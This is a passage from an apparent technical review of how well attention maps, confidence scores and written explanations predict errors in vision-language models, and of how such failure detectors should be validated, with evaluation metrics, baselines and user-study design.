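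Thirty participants per condition saw a question, the VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. On A-OKVQA, adding the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points compared with the explanation alone. It also lowered overreliance by 15.4 points and underreliance by 5.3 points. Random scores didn't bring the same benefit.

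A score's value seems to matter more than what people are told it measures. Participants did about equally well when He and colleagues showed the same scores under the wrong name or simply as "AI confidence". Calibration error, the gap between a score and the actual chance of being right, accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy across scores.

The user study didn't test whether the model's own probability would have done as well. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on A-OKVQA, the probability had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the product, although the product differed more between right and wrong answers. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions are much harder, the product was better on both measures. Part of the benefit may also come from using GPT-4o, a stronger model than LLaVA, as the second VLM. Scores from two smaller models also separated right from wrong answers,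 but nobody tested those scores on people. The participants were sighted, and blind users may judge differently.

### Readable signals and accurate ones

A person can read a heatmap or a single number, but the highest-scoring attention detectors use dozens or thousands of numbers and lose much of their accuracy when those numbers are summarized. Wen and colleagues' CADMP detector, for example, did much worse when given only the largest jump in attention, and Mann and colleagues could predict errors on POPE from full attention maps but not from the maps' sharpness.

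The study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues is an early example of the same trade-off. A threshold on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted failures with 60% accuracy. A network reached 61% using the top five confidences and 81% using all 1,000 answer probabilities. Another network reached 73% using Grad-CAM maps and the words of the question, though Grad-CAM maps hadn't helped people. The networks had far more training examples than the workers did, and part of the 73% may come from the question. Still, a heatmap can contain information that people can't get by looking at it.

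There are partial exceptions. The two-part score for written explanations is a single number that people used successfully. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) scores how much a model's output changes when the image does. Errors are most common when both this score and the model's confidence are low, but some confident errors also have low scores. A reader could easily understand a warning that the answer would have been much the same with a different picture.

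Mann and colleagues advise against showing people attention maps as signs of trustworthiness, because a map's sharpness doesn't predict whether the model's answer is correct. The advice is sensible, but the user studies are better evidence for it, because people who see a heatmap can judge which part of the image it highlights as well as how sharp it is.

A detector that reads thousands of attention values is arguably still an explanation. Its inputs describe how the model processed the image, and researchers can examine which heads and layers it relies on, as Zohrabi and colleagues did. An explanation doesn't have to be simple enough for everyone to understand.

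The argument against this is that an explanation should give a reason someone can check. Such a detector gives only a risk score, like a hidden-state probe, and would itself need explaining. This objection is more convincing when the goal is human oversight. The success of such detectors is not a reason to show people heatmaps. A system could use the detector to decide which answers need checking and the heatmap to suggest where to look, but the heatmap's usefulness would need a separate test with people.

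### Whether a good predictor has to be faithful

An unfaithful explanation can still help predict failures, and the scores for written explanations may be an example. In most of the experiments by He and colleagues, the model answered first and explained afterwards, so the text couldn't have caused the answer and may not describe how the model reached it. Checking the text against the picture still helped identify wrong answers. A model that misread the picture is likely to give an explanation that doesn't match it, whatever actually caused the answer.

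Attention can also predict errors without being faithful. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested faithfulness in a text classifier by giving film reviews random labels, then changing every article to "the" in reviews with one label and "a" in reviews with the other. Only the articles could reveal the label, and the classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used them. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. The attention map would badly mislead anyone trying to learn what the classifier relied on, but some pattern in it might still have correlated with errors.

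The argument for requiring faithfulness is that a correlation between a signal and a model's errors can disappear. SVAR ranked LLaVA's hallucinated objects well until Chen and colleagues asked the model for the smallest objects first, which changed where errors appeared in the caption. A signal that tracks the cause of an error is more likely to keep working after such a change. Even a faithful signal can miss errors, though, because a model can make a new kind of mistake while relying on the right evidence.

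How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on what the explanation is used for. A program that only decides whether to abstain can use an unfaithful signal as long as tests on current data show that it works, but a person who wants to correct the answer needs to know what went wrong. If the heatmap marks the rug when the model relied on the leash, cropping the rug out of the photograph won't correct the answer.

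## What validation would show that an explanation is useful for reliability

The evidence needed to validate an explanation also depends on how it will be used. Studies of VLMs disagree partly because each used its own labels, baselines and measures. A test that could resolve the disagreement would fix these in advance, in roughly this order.

### 1. Define the failure and the decision

How failure is labeled can change which detectors look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested error detectors for text-only models against two sets of labels for the same answers. One set came from ROUGE, which counts an answer as wrong if its wording overlaps too little with a reference answer. The other came from a second language model, whose labels matched human judgments much better. For Mistral-7B's answers to Google search questions, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852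 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the language model's labels. ROUGE depends on answer length, so a detector that responds to length can seem to detect errors.

The label should also record whether the model was wrong, not something that often accompanies errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticize research that aims to catch a classifier's mistakes but tests whether a method can spot unusual images. A classifier may get an unusual image right and an ordinary one wrong.

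The right measure depends on the decision the explanation will support. If the system will abstain from some questions, the test should measure the error rate among the answers it gives, when it answers a share of questions its operator can accept. If it will raise alerts, the test should measure what share of alerts flag actual errors, at the error rate expected in use. If it will inform a person, the test has to measure that person's decisions.

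Some errors are also more serious than others. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a VLM that reports a collapsed lung on a normal chest X-ray, which could lead to an unnecessary chest tube. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same error rate at every coverage even though one makes more serious errors. If errors differ in seriousness, researchers should decide how much weight to give each type before they see the results.

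### 2. Choose the signal on separate photographs

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and a researcher who tests them all will find some that seem to predict errors. Suppose no head has any relation to correctness and the test set has 200 answers, 25 of them wrong. Each head's AUROC would then vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the heads were independent, the best of the 1,024 would score about 0.70 by chance. Real heads are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

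Researchers should therefore train the detector on one set of answers, choose its layers, heads and cut-off on another, and use a third set once, for the final result. Mann and colleagues did this for their hidden-state probes. Wen and colleagues chose CADMP's cut-off on validation data, but they don't say which data they used to compare mask sizes and colours. CADMP uses the size and colour that scored best, but the choice made little difference to the scores, so any inflation of the final result should be small.

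Studies also need to report clearly which layer they probe. Mann and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.956 for the probe on LLaVA's best layer and 0.620 for a linear probe on its final hidden state. But the layer they recommend for LLaVA is 31, which is the last layer when counting from 0 as they do, so both figures seem to come from the same layer. The two probes may differ in a way the paper doesn't explain. A replication could show which figure to believe.

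The three sets shouldn't share photographs. If questions about the same photograph of a kitchen appear in both the training and test sets, the detector can do well by recognizing the kitchen. Mann and colleagues describe a stratified split, which normally keeps the share of right answers equal across the sets, but they don't mention keeping each photograph in a single set.

### 3. Compare the signal with strong, simple baselines

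The baselines should include the answer's probability, its entropy, self-consistency and a hidden-state probe trained on the same examples. They should also include a classifier that uses only a word's position, the answer's length and the type of question.

Simple baselines are often hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on ordinary test images and on several kinds of altered or unfamiliar ones. No published method consistently outperformed using the highest probability in the classifier's output as the confidence score.

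Rounding can also make this baseline look weak. At low precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those answers. For one classifier, Jaeger and colleagues found that the probability's AUROC was 0.693 with 16-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit and 0.949 with 64-bit. People often run VLMs with 16-bit numbers, so a fair comparison should convert the model's raw scores to a higher precision before computing probabilities.

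*HalluCXR* shows why results need to be reported separately for each task. Wang and Li gave six models 856 chest X-rays with three prompts: describe the findings, answer yes or no about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. They counted an output as a failure if it invented or missed a finding. Output length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.782, and they conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

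But the prompts differ greatly in both length and difficulty. Averaged over the models, 95% of the diagnoses contained an error, compared with 87% of the descriptions and 33% of the yes-or-no answers. These rates imply that a classifier using only the prompt type would have an AUROC of about 0.84, higher than the AUROC for length. Among the yes-or-no answers, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

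Length still had an AUROC of 0.789 among the diagnoses, but this may mostly reflect differences between models. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, only selects findings from a list. Its outputs were by far the shortest, and it produced about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses. Predicting errors only from whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Wang and Li also report AUROCs for each model, as high as 0.908, but these again combine the three prompts. A convincing result would keep both the model and the prompt fixed.

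Matching is another way to control for length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) studied text-only models that answer from retrieved documents. It matched hallucinated and correct answers by length until length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53. If an uncertainty score still predicted hallucination after matching, something other than length had to explain it. VLM researchers could similarly match words by their position in the caption, but they would have to discard words that have no match.

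### 4. Measure the errors that remain

Suppose a VLM gives 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong, and the system may reject 200 answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| How the system chooses what to reject | Errors rejected | Errors among the 800 answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Attention score | 60 | 140 | 17.5% |
| Confidence | 100 | 100 | 12.5% |
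| Attention and confidence together | 110 | 90 | 11.25% |

The attention score catches 20 more errors than random rejection, so a comparison with chance alone would correctly show that attention predicts failure. But confidence catches 40 more errors than attention. For an operator who already uses confidence, the attention score's value is that combining the two catches 10 more errors than confidence alone.

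Ten errors could be luck. Let $b$ be the number of errors that only the combination rejects, and $c$ the number that only confidence rejects. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain is

$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

If the combination catches every error that confidence catches and 10 more, then $b=10$ and $c=0$, and the interval runs from about 4 to 16. If it catches 30 new errors but misses 20 that confidence caught, the gain is still 10, but the interval runs from −4 to 24. Testing four times as many answers with the same proportions would give a gain of 40, with an interval from 12 to 68. A study should therefore report how much the two sets of rejected errors overlap.

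The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but several answers about one photograph aren't. Researchers can handle this by bootstrapping over photographs, which means drawing photographs at random with replacement, each with all its answers, recalculating the gain, and repeating this thousands of times.

#### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't take into account the limit of 200 rejections or the share of answers that are wrong. It also doesn't measure calibration, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports calibration separately from ranking.

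An operator also needs to know whether a cut-off does what it's supposed to do. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a cut-off for each of several target error rates $\alpha$ and measures the error rate $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ on new answers. The target calibration error is

$$\text{TCE} = \text{average over } \alpha \text{ of } |R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|$$

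If the target is 10% and 14% of the answers given turn out to be wrong, that target contributes 4 percentage points.

#### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers given at every possible coverage. Researchers often summarize it by its area, AURC. With $N$ answers in order from most to least certain, and $e_i$ equal to 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right,

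$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, where lower is better, as the main measure because it reflects both how many errors a model makes and how well the score detects them. This matters when a method changes the model's answers, for example by making it reason first, because the method may then get a high AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

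For the same reason, AURC depends heavily on accuracy. A useless score has an AURC of about 0.05 on a model with 5% errors, while a fairly good score on a model with 20% errors may have a higher, and therefore worse, AURC. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a version that rescales AURC between the values for a random and a perfect ranking. The simplest precaution is to compare scores only on the same answers.

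AURC also gives a great deal of weight to the most confident errors, a problem that rescaling doesn't fix. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error at the top of the list counts for more because it raises the error rate at every coverage. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 0.0075 to the AURC and an error in the middle adds 0.0007, so the first counts about eleven times as much. In one test on small photographs, AURC favoured a system that was worse in both accuracy and ranking, because the better system made a few very confident errors. Many of the two systems' most confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. POPE's labelling errors could distort AURC in the same way.

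Traub and colleagues propose a different area, AUGRC. At each coverage, it uses the share of all answers that are wrong and get through, instead of the error rate among the answers given. For confidence in the worked example, that is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, instead of 12.5%. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. If $a$ is the model's accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

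For a model that is right 80% of the time, a score with an AUROC of 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.052, compared with 0.10 for a useless score and 0.02 for a perfect one. On five of six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC changed which three of 13 scores ranked highest.

AUGRC is useful for comparing whole systems. When several explanation signals are compared on the same VLM answers, accuracy doesn't vary between them, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. In that case, the error rate at the planned coverage is more informative than either.

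Ties can also distort these curves. With ten samples, self-consistency has at most ten possible values, so answers often share a score, and the order of tied answers is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* therefore uses the expected result over random orders of the tied answers.

### 5. Change the dataset and the model

After the main test, researchers should apply the detector to another dataset without changing it or its cut-off. This can reveal shortcuts that a test on similar data would miss. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a hidden-state probe that seemed to recognize true statements but did no better than chance once researchers negated the sentences. Researchers should therefore test the baselines in the same way as the explanation signal.

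Testing on one new dataset isn't enough, because a method can work well on one kind of change in the data but not on others. In Jaeger and colleagues' study, methods for detecting unfamiliar images did best when the new images were very different from the training data, but the classifier's own probability did better on subtler changes. Tests of a VLM could include new kinds of object, damaged photographs and a prompt that changes where errors appear in a caption.

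Testing on another model is harder because a detector that takes 1,024 numbers from LLaVA's attention heads can't run on a VLM with a different number of heads. Researchers can keep the procedure for building the detector fixed, including how to choose the layers and how many labelled answers to use, and apply it to models they named beforehand. If the procedure needs adjusting for each model, researchers should report how many labelled answers that took.

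### 6. Check what the signal depends on

Researchers who test a heatmap's faithfulness by hiding the region it highlights also need to hide random regions of the same size, since any grey patch may disturb the model. Wen and colleagues found that CADMP's mask gave better detection than masks over random, central or least-attended regions. This is good evidence that the choice of region matters, although the comparison measures the detector's performance rather than measuring faithfulness directly.

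#### Sanity checks with randomised models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that drops negative signals, kept producing similar maps of the object's outline even though the classifier could no longer recognize anything. They also compared heatmaps from a normal classifier with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

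A map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized can't explain what the model has learned. It could still predict errors, because cluttered photographs have many edges and may also be harder for the model, but a simple measure of clutter would then probably work as well. Passing this randomization check isn't evidence that a map predicts errors. Grad-CAM responds to the weights, but it hardly distinguished grounded answers from ungrounded ones in Reich and colleagues' study.

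A more direct test for failure prediction would be to compute the same score from a copy of the VLM with random weights, using the original model's caption, and check whether this score predicts the original model's errors. If it does, the trained weights aren't responsible for that part of the score's success.

SVAR, the total attention on the image, shows how this could happen. Suppose the copy spreads its attention evenly over 576 image patches, 40 tokens of instructions and the words written so far. The image's share is $576/626$ (92%) after 10 words and $576/716$ (80%) after 100. This share falls with every word, so it ranks words exactly by position. In Chen and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, position alone did slightly better than SVAR from the trained model. A copy with random weights wouldn't spread its attention perfectly evenly, but its score would probably still fall as the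 caption gets longer.

#### Impossibility results for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the set of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on complete and linear attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model responds to changes near an input. Attributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input. They are linear if the attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

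Suppose a model has one input, and its score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Completeness then requires an attribution of 1, whether the score is rising, flat or falling at the actual input. The attribution therefore can't show whether a small increase in the input would raise the score.

The theorem means that a method's mathematical properties don't show that it is useful. It is also a reason to use direct tests, such as hiding the dog and running the model again.

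The theorem doesn't show that attributions can't predict errors. Its proof considers the worst case over many possible models, while a particular VLM may behave much more regularly on real photographs. It also concerns how a model's output responds to changes in the input, not whether the output is correct. Integrated gradients could therefore pass the tests above without contradicting the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover attention maps, which aren't complete or linear in this sense.

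### 7. Run a controlled trial if people will see the explanation

A detector's AUROC can't show whether a heatmap helps people, since earlier user studies found that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. A trial should randomly assign people to see one of four things:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's confidence
- the answer, the confidence and the explanation
- the answer, the confidence and a decoy, such as a heatmap from a model with random weights

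If the decoy works as well as the explanation, people are responding to the presence of a heatmap, not the information in it. The confidence group shows whether a single number would be enough.

The trial should include about the same share of wrong answers as people will see in actual use, and it should report overreliance and underreliance separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, each group must make about 350 judgments of wrong answers. If 20% of the answers are wrong, each group must make 1,750 judgments in total, or 35 people judging 50 answers each. The real number would be higher, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

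The participants should be the people who will use the system. Blind people can't use a heatmap, so a trial with them would have to test spoken warnings or text.

### How the published studies compare

The table covers the main studies of attention as a failure predictor and notes the closest work where none of them meets a requirement.

| Requirement | Studies that meet it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
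| Choices made on separate data | Mann and colleagues; Wen and colleagues for the cut-off | Wen and colleagues don't say how they chose the mask |
| No photographs shared between training and test data | Zhang and colleagues; Wen and colleagues for captions; Chen and colleagues | Mann and colleagues don't mention it |
| Comparison with the model's confidence | Mann, Wen, Chen and their colleagues | Wen and colleagues omit self-consistency |
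| Comparison with a trained hidden-state probe | Mann and colleagues | The test had few wrong answers |
| Comparison with word position | Chen and colleagues; Zohrabi and colleagues | Only captions need this control |
| Separate results for each task | Wen and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Mann and colleagues' main correlations combine several tasks |
| Added value over confidence | Zohrabi and colleagues | One older model and one task |
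| New dataset without retraining | Wen and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues don't test whether the cut-off still works |
| More than one model | All six studies | Trained detectors need new training for each model |
| Intervention with a control | Jiang and colleagues; Wen and colleagues | Mann and colleagues didn't mask random patches |
| Model with random weights | None | Chen and colleagues' blank image is the closest test |
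| Controlled trial with people | None | He and colleagues tested scores for written explanations, but not against the model's own probability |
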